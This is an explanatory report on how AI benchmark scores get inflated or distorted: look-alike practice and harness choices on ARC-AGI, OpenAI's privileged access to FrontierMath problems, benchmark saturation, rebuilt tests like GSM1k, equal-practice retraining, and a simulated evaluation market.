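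The private puzzles provide a better check on leakage. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the competition results released on 4 December 2026 solved 91.25 percent of the private ARC-AGI-2 set. The winning systems can run offline, and the set had never gone to companies' servers, so its puzzles had almost no chance to leak. The best company model on ARC Prize's list scored 95.8 percent on the semi-private set. These are different systems, but the offline result suggests that leaked answers are not needed to explain the companies' scores. Practice on similar puzzles could still explain part of both results.

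### Training on look-alike puzzles

Entrants to the prize competition openly train on puzzles that resemble the test. One public collection contains 400,000 of them. A program called Re-ARC generates unlimited new examples of the 400 public training tasks by applying the same rules to different grids. NVARC, the team that won in 2025, mixed concepts to make puzzles with new rules. Vahdati and colleagues report that this produced 103,000 valid puzzles.

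Training on similar puzzles works because the hidden puzzles, though individually new, draw on a limited set of ideas. Suppose, using invented numbers, that practice covers 80 percent of the kinds of rule in the test and raises accuracy on those kinds from 30 to 70 percent. The total score then rises by 0.8 × (70 − 30) = 32 points, from 30 to 62 percent. If the public and hidden puzzles contain the same mix of rules, both scores rise by 32 points and the difference between them stays at zero. The system still scores 30 percent on the kinds of rule that the practice did not cover.

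In their report on 2025, Chollet and colleagues argue that something like this is now happening with companies' models. They designed ARC-AGI to catch systems that memorise examples and so do badly on unseen puzzles. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can adapt what they know to somewhat different tasks. They can therefore overfit a test without seeing its hidden items, if the public and private tasks are similar enough and their training included plenty of public material.

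Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gives a model each grid as rows of digits, and its instructions mention neither ARC nor colours. But in its reasoning, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC assigns to those digits. The model is unlikely to have taken them from another convention. In the standard colour codes for computer terminals, for instance, green is 2 and magenta is 5.

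This is good evidence that the model's training data contained ARC material, but little evidence of how much that material helped. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, so an ordinary web crawl would collect them and articles about them. A model could have learned the colours from this material and still have to work out the rule of each new puzzle. Chollet and colleagues write that the overfitting is happening "accidentally or intentionally, although we cannot determine which", and that they cannot measure its effect on scores.

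The threat of a ban might deter a company from deliberately generating puzzles similar to the hidden ones, but it would not prevent accidental exposure to such puzzles. Tighter secrecy would help with neither problem. ARC Prize could make the hidden puzzles less like the public ones, but developers would then know less about what the test requires, and scores on the two sets would be harder to compare.

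### Telling skill from familiarity

Practice on similar puzzles may also teach real skill. Chollet and colleagues themselves regard the reasoning models' adaptability as genuine progress. A model that practised on grid puzzles and can now solve new ones is good at grid puzzles, so the practice does not inflate its score as a measure of that skill. But ARC-AGI is meant to measure how well a system copes with tasks it could not prepare for, and practice makes the score too high as a measure of that ability.

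An experiment could show how far the skill extends. Researchers would train one copy of a model on look-alike puzzles, train a second on the same amount of unrelated reasoning work, and leave a third unchanged. They would then test all three on new ARC puzzles, the same puzzles with the digits replaced by arbitrary symbols, and tasks that use the same basic ideas in a different form, such as a game. Comparing the second copy with the third would show how much of any gain came from more training alone. The table gives the gain to expect from look-alike practice under each explanation.

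| What the practice taught | New ARC puzzles | Disguised ARC puzzles | Same ideas in another form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with ARC's format | Gain | Little or no gain | Little or no gain |
| Skill at grid puzzles | Gain | Gain | Little or no gain |
| Broader reasoning | Gain | Gain | Gain |

Researchers could do this with a model whose weights are public. They cannot retrain a company's private model, so they have to compare the progress of successive models on different tests. Vahdati and colleagues found that scores fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 across very different kinds of system, but this comparison is hard to interpret because ARC Prize deliberately made the second version harder.

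### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, changes the form of the test to small games with no instructions. The player sees a grid, tries actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who are new to the game.

At first, skill at the older puzzles did not seem to carry over to ARC-AGI-3. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.78 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The low score was partly due to the harness, the software that passes each game screen to the model and returns its moves. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results from the company's own harness, which kept the reasoning and condensed the older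 parts of a long session. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores used one standard set-up, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair.

By September, ARC Prize had decided to report results from both its Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses a company's own features for preserving reasoning and condensing long sessions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run.

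| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. Using the adapter is not gaming in itself, because a model that remembers its own reasoning does play better, and customers can use the same settings. But it is misleading to compare a score from the adapter with one from the standard harness. TNW admits that its own coverage did this when it set Astra's 99.9 percent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, still about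 eight times Sol's score.

Testing at several effort levels restores some of the choice that the single-run rule removes, because people tend to quote the highest score. It made little difference here. The best adapter score in the table was at most 1.5 points above the others, and the standard scores rose steadily with effort, which suggests a real effect more than a lucky run. Each of the eight runs cost more than $10,000, the maximum that ARC Prize's policy sets for one run on semi-private tasks.

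Developers have more freedom outside the official tests. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them. They ran one model first, reran every game that scored below 80 with another, and kept the higher score for each game, another form of best-of-N selection. They disclose that the result covers only public games and that ARC Prize has not verified it. Public games can be a poor guide to the hidden ones. ARC Prize mentions a prize-winning competitor who found that checks on public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

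The public games may also serve as practice material. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, well above any earlier model. The Decoder notes that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the format became public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles. There is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by another author, Opus 5's score was statistically indistinguishable from those of Fable 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. This would be expected if some of the gain were specific to ARC-AGI-3, but the comparison is indirect because neither Fable 5 nor Kimi K3 has a verified ARC-AGI-3 score.

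Progress then became too fast for yearly releases to keep the test ahead of developers. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on the semi-private games and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. Astra reached 99.9 percent with the adapter in early September, less than six months after the launch. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. This looks more like reasoning than recall, but a model could also have learned the habit by practising on similar games. Giving successive models a private set of games in an unfamiliar format, as Witness does, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

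## FrontierMath: a restricted test that its funder could see

FrontierMath is a test of advanced mathematics with unpublished problems. Its sponsor, OpenAI, can read nearly all the problems and most of the solutions, and is also one of the companies whose models the test compares. ARC Prize, by contrast, gives its sponsors no access to its hidden puzzles.

The research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems. Each has a definite answer, such as a very large integer, that a program can check and a model is unlikely to guess. The first 300 problems form Tiers 1 to 3, which range from undergraduate mathematics to questions that would take a specialist several days. Tier 4 later added 50 research-level problems.

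### What OpenAI paid for and when the public learned of it

Epoch's contributors signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or write them up in shared online editors. According to The Decoder, most believed that only Epoch would use their work.

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, with a FrontierMath score of just over 25 percent. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored below 2 percent in Epoch's tests. The same day, Epoch added a line to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark". No earlier version had mentioned the company. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, pointed this out and included a second-hand report that OpenAI also had the questions and answers.

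Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch confirmed in a reply to the post that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing this until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally that the material "will not be used in model training".

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the full terms later that month. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems and owned them. It would have all the problem statements and all the solutions except those to a held-out set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else. Before the November launch, Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI, but it received permission only shortly before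 the o3 announcement. The contract had always allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an unnamed AI company was paying, but Epoch had not told them consistently.

Epoch's accounts of the held-out set conflicted. Besiroglu described it as "unseen-by-OpenAI", while Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI would see the held-out questions but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer called the messages "muddled" and wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen.

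An OpenAI employee, identified only as "Nat from OpenAI" by the Effective Altruism Forum user bruce, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all, and had not trained on anything derived from or inspired by it. This statement covers only those two models, but it goes further than the verbal agreement Besiroglu described, because it also rules out training on problems modeled on FrontierMath and using FrontierMath scores to choose between versions of a model.

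### Why o3 scored 25 percent and then 10 percent

OpenAI had run the December test itself. Epoch tested the released o3 and published a score of about 10 percent on 18 April 2025 (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The 15-point difference is about four standard errors for tests of this size, so luck in the choice of problems cannot explain it.

OpenAI used an early set of 180 problems and Epoch a later set of 290. A score of 25 percent on the early set means about 45 problems solved. If the later set includes the early one, the December system would have scored at least 15.5 percent on it even after failing all 110 new problems. In that case, the new problems can explain only part of the fall.

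The model had changed too. OpenAI told the ARC Prize Foundation that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, tuned for chat and products and running with less computing power. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI also said that the company had optimised the released model for cost and usefulness, according to Candid.Technology. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the preview scored 76 percent on the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 at its lower computing level. The released model scored 53 percent at medium effort, the highest setting at which it returned enough answers to score. OpenAI had no privileged access to those puzzles, so scores can drop this much between versions without such access. Some of the drop may still reflect training, because OpenAI said the preview had trained on 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset and the released model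 had not trained on it directly.

Computing power at test time was probably the biggest reason OpenAI's score for o3 was higher than Epoch's. OpenAI's December results included a second, lower score that matched what Epoch later found, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. The figure above 25 percent came from a set-up with far more computing power. There was a similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported that it solved over 32 percent of FrontierMath on the first attempt when told to use a Python tool, while Epoch's own run gave 11 percent.

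Later experiments show how much such settings can change a score. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 scored 25 percent with the usual limit on the length of its work and 29 percent with a limit ten times as high. Over 32 runs, it solved 46 percent of the problems at least once. A system that makes many attempts at each problem and can identify its correct answers could include much of that 46 percent in a single reported score.

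Prior access is a poor explanation for the gap, because OpenAI had the same access when it obtained the lower December score as when it obtained the higher one. Access could account for the difference only if OpenAI had tuned the more powerful set-up on FrontierMath, which the employee denied. But access could have raised all the scores alike, including Epoch's 10 percent, and comparing them would not reveal the effect. Glazer thought OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before testing the model on held-out problems.

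### What access allows

OpenAI could have used its access to gain an advantage, but the access alone does not show that it did. The most obvious way would be to train a model on the problems and solutions, which the verbal agreement forbids. A company can also gain from running the test in-house. Commenters on the LessWrong post argued that this was the greater advantage, because a developer with its own copy can test many small models and half-trained versions and keep whatever raises the score. A company without a copy gets a result only when Epoch tests its model.

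By the best-of-N arithmetic, the best of 27 equally good versions, each scoring around 25 percent on 180 problems, would score about 6.5 points above its true level if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.75, the excess would be about 3 points. Using the scores to decide what to build next could add more, and neither effect requires training on FrontierMath problems.

By contrast, when Epoch tested Google's AI co-mathematician on Tier 4 in May 2026, Epoch typed in the problems and collected the answers itself. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), the developers did not see the problems or watch the system work on them. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, a record at the time, with no limit on how much computing it used.

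Because FrontierMath is restricted and one competitor has a copy, that competitor alone can run it at will. Before January 2025, readers had no reason to allow for this. If the test were public, every company could practise on it and readers could discount the scores accordingly. No company could practise on it if only Epoch held it.

The AI researcher Jason Rute (2025) thought the suspicion was excessive. People had trusted OpenAI and Google for years when they said they tried not to train on other mathematics tests, and he saw no reason for early access to change that. He is right that the promise was ordinary, but rivals could also download most of those other tests, so breaking the promise would have given a company less of a lead.

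Outsiders cannot check whether the promise is kept. Epoch can log the runs on its own machines, but OpenAI has its copy of the test on OpenAI's machines. A useful log would record who opened the files, every evaluation run on them and the model version used, and someone outside OpenAI would have to be able to inspect it. Neither Epoch nor OpenAI mentions such a log in its statements. A mathematician who had contributed problems doubted that even a written agreement would help much, because nobody could easily verify compliance and people often train on data without noticing. Others replied that a written commitment would at least raise the legal risk of breaking it.

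### Scores on visible and held-out problems

Comparing scores on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has with scores on the held-out problems can partly replace such a log. The holdout is stronger for Tier 4 than for the earlier tiers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports which parts of the private test OpenAI had in 2026.

| Part of the test | Questions OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
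|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 (290 problems) | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 (48 problems) | 28 | 28 |

Epoch has published the split between held-out and other solved problems for several OpenAI models. GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them came from the held-out set. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5.2 Pro.

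| Model | Tier | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 4 | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1 to 3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had not received, the opposite of what over-optimisation would produce. Epoch concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". On Tiers 1 to 3, scores were higher on the problems that OpenAI had received. Epoch found that GPT-5.4 Pro's difference was not statistically significant on either Tier 4 or Tiers 1 to 3.

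These comparisons can detect only large effects and could miss an advantage big enough to change the ranking of models. With 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the 95 percent interval for GPT-5.4 Pro's 10-point difference runs from about −5 to 25. If the whole difference were inflation, it would have raised the overall score by about eight points, because four-fifths of the problems are visible. That is about the same as the lead OpenAI reported in April 2026, when it listed GPT-5.5 at 51.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 43.8 percent.

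The reversed result on Tier 4 probably means that the 20 held-out problems are easier, which could hide some inflation in OpenAI's scores on the other 28. Models from other companies would help to settle this, since their developers have seen neither part. If these models also score about 30 points higher on the held-out problems, the gap comes from the problems' difficulty. If their gap is clearly larger than that of OpenAI's models, access may have raised OpenAI's scores on the visible part. Epoch tests those models on the same problems, so it could publish the comparison without revealing any questions.

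In June 2026 Epoch released a second version of the test after an audit found mistakes in 42 percent of the problems. A model that had memorised the original answers would reproduce the wrong ones and lose credit once Epoch corrected them. Instead, scores rose across the board and the ranking stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This is evidence against wholesale memorisation of the solutions, although some corrections may have changed the question and left the answer alone. It does not show whether a developer gained an advantage by using the test to choose between model versions.

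Developers have not needed access to get a top score either. When the second version of FrontierMath came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88 percent on Tier 4.

### Access terms for the newer tests

The second version of FrontierMath has 338 problems, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch has become more open about who pays for its work. In a note before the summary of *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Epoch disclosed that Google had commissioned this study of its model and said that Epoch had kept editorial control.

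It also changed the terms for new tests. FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI released in 2026 with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, consists of problems that no mathematician has solved, so there are no solutions to leak. The problems are public, but the programs that check proposed answers are not. In *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI commits to selling access to these programs on the same terms to every buyer, and never exclusively. It reports that it alone owns the test and that OpenAI is so far the only buyer.

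Buyers can use a checker as often as they like. Repeated guessing is much less of a problem here because an answer that passes should be a real discovery, unless the checker is faulty and accepts something weaker than the mathematicians intended. Buyers must report successes to Epoch and to the mathematician who proposed the problem, but the published terms do not require them to report failed attempts. Readers may therefore learn that a model solved a problem without learning how many tries it took.

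In September 2026, Epoch AI went further by publishing a set of 68 open problems linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI does not try to keep solutions secret and expects them to reach training data eventually. When that happens, it can exclude every problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This method treats every company alike and does not depend on promises from any of them, but each solved problem leaves fewer for comparing later models.

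## Hidden and public tests compared: sixty benchmarks and a simulated market

ARC-AGI and FrontierMath show what can happen to one restricted test, but not whether hiding tests helps on average. Researchers have studied that question by comparing many benchmarks at once, rebuilding public tests with new questions, and simulating a market in which an organiser can make its tests public or private.

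### Saturation in sixty benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines 60 text-based benchmarks for features that delay saturation. The benchmarks were drawn largely from the reports that major developers publish with their models. One hypothesis was that public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones.

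Their definition has two conditions. The top models' scores must be statistically alike, and they must be near the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. The index they built to measure saturation compares the lead of the best model over the fifth-best with the noise in the scores. If s1 and s5 are those two scores, as fractions, and n is the number of questions, then

SE = √( s1(1 − s1)/√n + s5(1 − s5)/√n )

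R = (s1 − s5) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the first model's lead grows. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated if its index is at least 0.7, which means a lead of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Because they take the best observed score as the ceiling, the index doesn't test the second condition separately. A benchmark would count as highly saturated even if its top five models all scored 20 percent.

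The formula also divides by √n where an ordinary standard error would divide by n. The researchers chose this because their tests ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have looked unsaturated almost automatically. But it also means that a 10,000-question test with top scores near 90 percent counts as highly saturated even with a lead of 2.5 points, which is about six ordinary standard errors. When the researchers divided by n or ignored test size altogether, the benchmarks stayed in a similar order, but only about a fifth remained in the same category out of the study's five.

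Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated by the chosen index, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more. Larger tests were less saturated. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks (54.5 percent of those over five years old, against 42.9 percent of those under two), though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and advise organisers not to rely on secrecy alone as a long-term defence.

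That advice may be sound, but the comparison behind it is very weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy had no effect, four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would include no highly saturated ones about 6 percent of the time, so even finding none among the private tests would have missed the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. If secrecy halved the share of benchmarks that were highly saturated, from 48 to 24 percent, two or more of the four would still be highly saturated about a quarter of the time. The researchers also compared the index itself, which uses more information than the categories, but four values are too few to rule out a large benefit.

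Saturation also does not measure gaming, a problem that a bigger sample would not solve. A hidden arithmetic test will saturate once several models have learned arithmetic. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this, calling saturation a neutral phenomenon that may reflect mastery. Scores can also bunch together because the scoring is faulty, as when tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions. Gaming can even lower the saturation index. If five models are tied at 80 percent and one developer inflates its score to 85, the benchmark appears to separate the models better.

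The study names ARC-AGI as an expert-built benchmark that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. The leading scores on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles have since clustered near the maximum, so hiding those puzzles did not prevent saturation either. Telling whether it prevented gaming as scores rose would require comparing results on familiar and unfamiliar items.

### Rebuilding a public test

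One way to compare hidden and public tests is to write a new test that matches a public one and see how far scores fall. Recht and colleagues did this for image classifiers in 2019. Zhang, Da and colleagues followed their example in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), using GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The team, at the data company Scale AI, had people write 1,205 new problems without help from any language model and called the set GSM1k.

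A fall in scores means little if the new problems are harder, so the team went to some trouble over the match. Writers aimed for the same mix of solution lengths as GSM8K. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. It also dropped some of the rest so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's. Then it ran three checks:

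- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the newcomer 21.8 percent of the time, when guessing would give 20 percent.
- Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were if anything slightly easier.
- Two language models whose training data predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

The largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy, and so did many lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. For a model that solves 70 percent of the problems, the difference between the two tests has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so an 8-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance, even as the largest of many drops. For a model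 that solves 95 percent, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so the comparison could miss a point or two of inflation.

Memorisation seems to explain part of the drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's problems tended to lose more points, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. But the models could also solve problems they had not memorised. Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved more than half of the new problems.

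Zhang and colleagues considered two reasons why the leading models' scores held up on the hidden test. Their developers may have cleaned the training data better, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic that having seen the public test made no difference. The researchers leaned towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of overfitting, and a company is unlikely to clean the data for only one of its models. If they are right, a hidden arithmetic test mainly protects against inflated scores for weaker models and becomes less useful as models improve.

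*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) applied the same idea to a different kind of question. It built a retro-holdout, a hidden test made afterwards to match a public one, for the part of TruthfulQA that asks about common misconceptions. The new questions passed four tests designed to detect any difference from the originals. The study then measured the gap between public and hidden scores for 20 models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the inflation reached 16 points for some models on such tests, and uses that figure to set up a simulation.

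All these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and rebuilt tests go out of date quickly. The TruthfulQA copy works only for models whose training data end before 2024, and the GSM1k team promised to publish its problems by June 2025. More recent checks often alter existing tasks instead of commissioning new ones, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did with coding tasks.

A close match between the old and new tests also limits what this method can find. Practice on similar problems raises a model's scores on both GSM8K and GSM1k, just as practice on look-alike puzzles does for ARC.

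### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect of such practice without knowing what was in any developer's training data. They divided 56 base models, which have had their main training but no further tuning for chat, into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around then, developers began to report practices such as adding question-and-answer material to the main training data, or choosing that data by its effect on benchmark scores.

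The researchers modelled accuracy as depending on the amount of computing used in training, plus a fixed bonus for newer models. For the same computing, newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then retested every model after giving it the same extra training, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the lead disappeared.

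Two further experiments supported the explanation. In one, the researchers tried to recreate the newer models' lead by training copies of all but the smallest older models on the practice material. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, close to the lead the newer models already had. Training both the copies and the originals further on the practice material removed the difference again.

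The other experiment changed only the form of the questions. HellaSwag tests common sense, and ARC Challenge (unrelated to ARC-AGI) contains school science questions. The usual scoring for both doesn't list the options in the question. It takes the answer to which the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no real lead over older ones under that scoring. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by more than 11 points on both benchmarks.

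| Test | Newer models' lead | Difference after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge as multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 |

Memorisation can't easily explain this pattern, because the science and common-sense questions were the same under both kinds of scoring. The newer models were better at multiple choice, so a secret test in the same format would have shown nearly the same lead, and its organiser would have had no reason to suspect anything.

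Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard the practice as misconduct. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Mexico City Olympics, which gave runners an advantage. The organisers did not ban it, and it became a normal way to prepare. The researchers doubt that anyone can detect or forbid practice for a test, so they recommend giving that practice to everyone.

How much of the lead was over-optimisation depends on what the test is for. MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, so the part of the lead that comes from skill at picking a letter is inflation. GSM8K is harder to judge, because a model that has worked through hundreds of thousands of maths problems may be better at maths. Giving its rivals equal practice would still erase its lead, because they would learn the same maths. The adjusted score shows how good a model can become with some training, which matters to someone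 who plans to adapt it, while someone who will use the model unchanged has more reason to look at the original score.

The shift in late 2023 may be displacement, or practice for the test may have grown because it worked. Developers commonly remove training text that overlaps with benchmark questions, which leaves similar material in place. But MMLU and GSM8K were public throughout, and nobody has measured whether the developers who filtered most carefully also practised most.

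Practice on benchmark material also affects rankings. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, before and after training each model on material for that benchmark. They measured how closely each pair of benchmarks agreed on the order of the models using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks ordered 24 percent of model pairs differently before the training and 12 percent after, on average. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

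Much of the conflict between rankings therefore seems to come from uneven preparation. But their agreement after extra training doesn't prove that the new order is right. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the extra training may bring out the advantage of size on every benchmark. The researchers also left out six benchmarks that showed anomalies during this training, such as no improvement in more than a fifth of the models.

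Giving models equal practice requires suitable material, because the choice affects their scores. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports that a small maths model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by more than 16 percent with the choice of training data. The study's alternative is to train on the test's own questions. A model first trains on one question with its answer, to learn the expected format. It then answers each remaining question many times without being told the correct answer, and training rewards its most frequent answer. Practising on the test would normally be cheating, so the study also included a check in which models trained on half of MATH500 and were tested on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost the same.

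With this method, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B nearly caught up with versions of itself that developers had trained specially for reasoning. Those versions led by an average of 27 points in published results, but the results came from different papers, so differences in testing may account for some of the lead. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, stayed ahead even after equal practice. It had learned from the output of a stronger model, which suggests that some of its improvement was real.

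None of these methods removes contamination, because a model that has memorised a test's answers still has them after more training. The methods also require retraining the model, so using them on a private model requires the cooperation of the company that owns it.

### A simulated market for evaluations

Dave and colleagues at Stanford asked what happens when developers, customers and investors all react to test scores. No real market has switched all its benchmarks from public to private while everything else stayed the same, so they simulated one.

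The simulation has six companies that develop models, one organisation that tests them, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of investor and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. Every model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (tasks with several steps). A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities plus some noise. The companies do not know the exact weights, but learn about them by comparing the scores they expected with the scores they got. They then decide how to spend their money. Customers also weight the abilities according to their needs. Software developers, for instance, care mostly about coding, and hospitals about safety.

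The researchers measured a score-satisfaction gap for each benchmark, which is the published score minus the satisfaction of the model's users, with most weight on users whose needs resemble what the benchmark tests. A positive gap means the score overstates how well the model serves those users.

The simulated market ran in pairs, with all 13 benchmarks public in one run and private in the other. In ten pairs, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the decisions for the companies, investors and regulator. Making the tests private brought the gap closer to zero on ten benchmarks. In all ten pairs, it widened the gap on the other three: Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning and Legal Reasoning. In another 50 pairs, fixed rules made the decisions, and the gap shrank on nine of the 13 benchmarks.

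Hiding a test can make it less informative, as the Clinical Reasoning benchmark shows. Its public version weights knowledge at 0.65 and reasoning at 0.20. Across all the benchmarks, though, reasoning has a higher weight than knowledge (about 0.26 against 0.16), so companies that chase scores become stronger at reasoning. The hidden version of Clinical Reasoning shifts some weight from knowledge to reasoning, the skill those companies have already built up.

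Suppose a model has invented ability scores of 70 out of 100 for reasoning, 55 for knowledge and 60 for everything else. Suppose also that the hidden test moves 0.22 of the weight, which is roughly enough to match the gap between the two versions in the simulation.

| | Reasoning weight | Knowledge weight | Other weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 58.8 |
| Hidden test | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 62.1 |

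The score rises by 3.3 points although the model is the same. If its users' satisfaction is 57, the gap between score and satisfaction grows from about 2 points to about 5. A test nominally about medicine now gives more weight to general reasoning. On a benchmark that mainly tests reasoning, the same kind of shift reduces the weight on the models' strongest ability, so the score falls.

Secrecy itself had very little effect in the simulation. When the researchers kept the tests private but left their weights unchanged as a control, each benchmark's gap widened in 40 to 70 percent of the runs, with no consistent direction. In the rule-based runs, scoring the same abilities with different weights accounted for at least 93 percent of the change. The companies' models in those runs ended up with almost the same abilities whether the tests were public or private.

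That last result is partly built into the simulation. In every run, 80 percent of what steers a company's research comes from its beliefs about benchmarks, so a company can't respond to secrecy by caring less about scores. The shift in weights also stands for memorised public questions, practice on the public format, and hidden questions chosen to test a different mix of skills. It represents memorisation badly, because new questions should lower a score that memorisation had raised, as they did for the weaker models on GSM1k, but in the simulation they can raise it.

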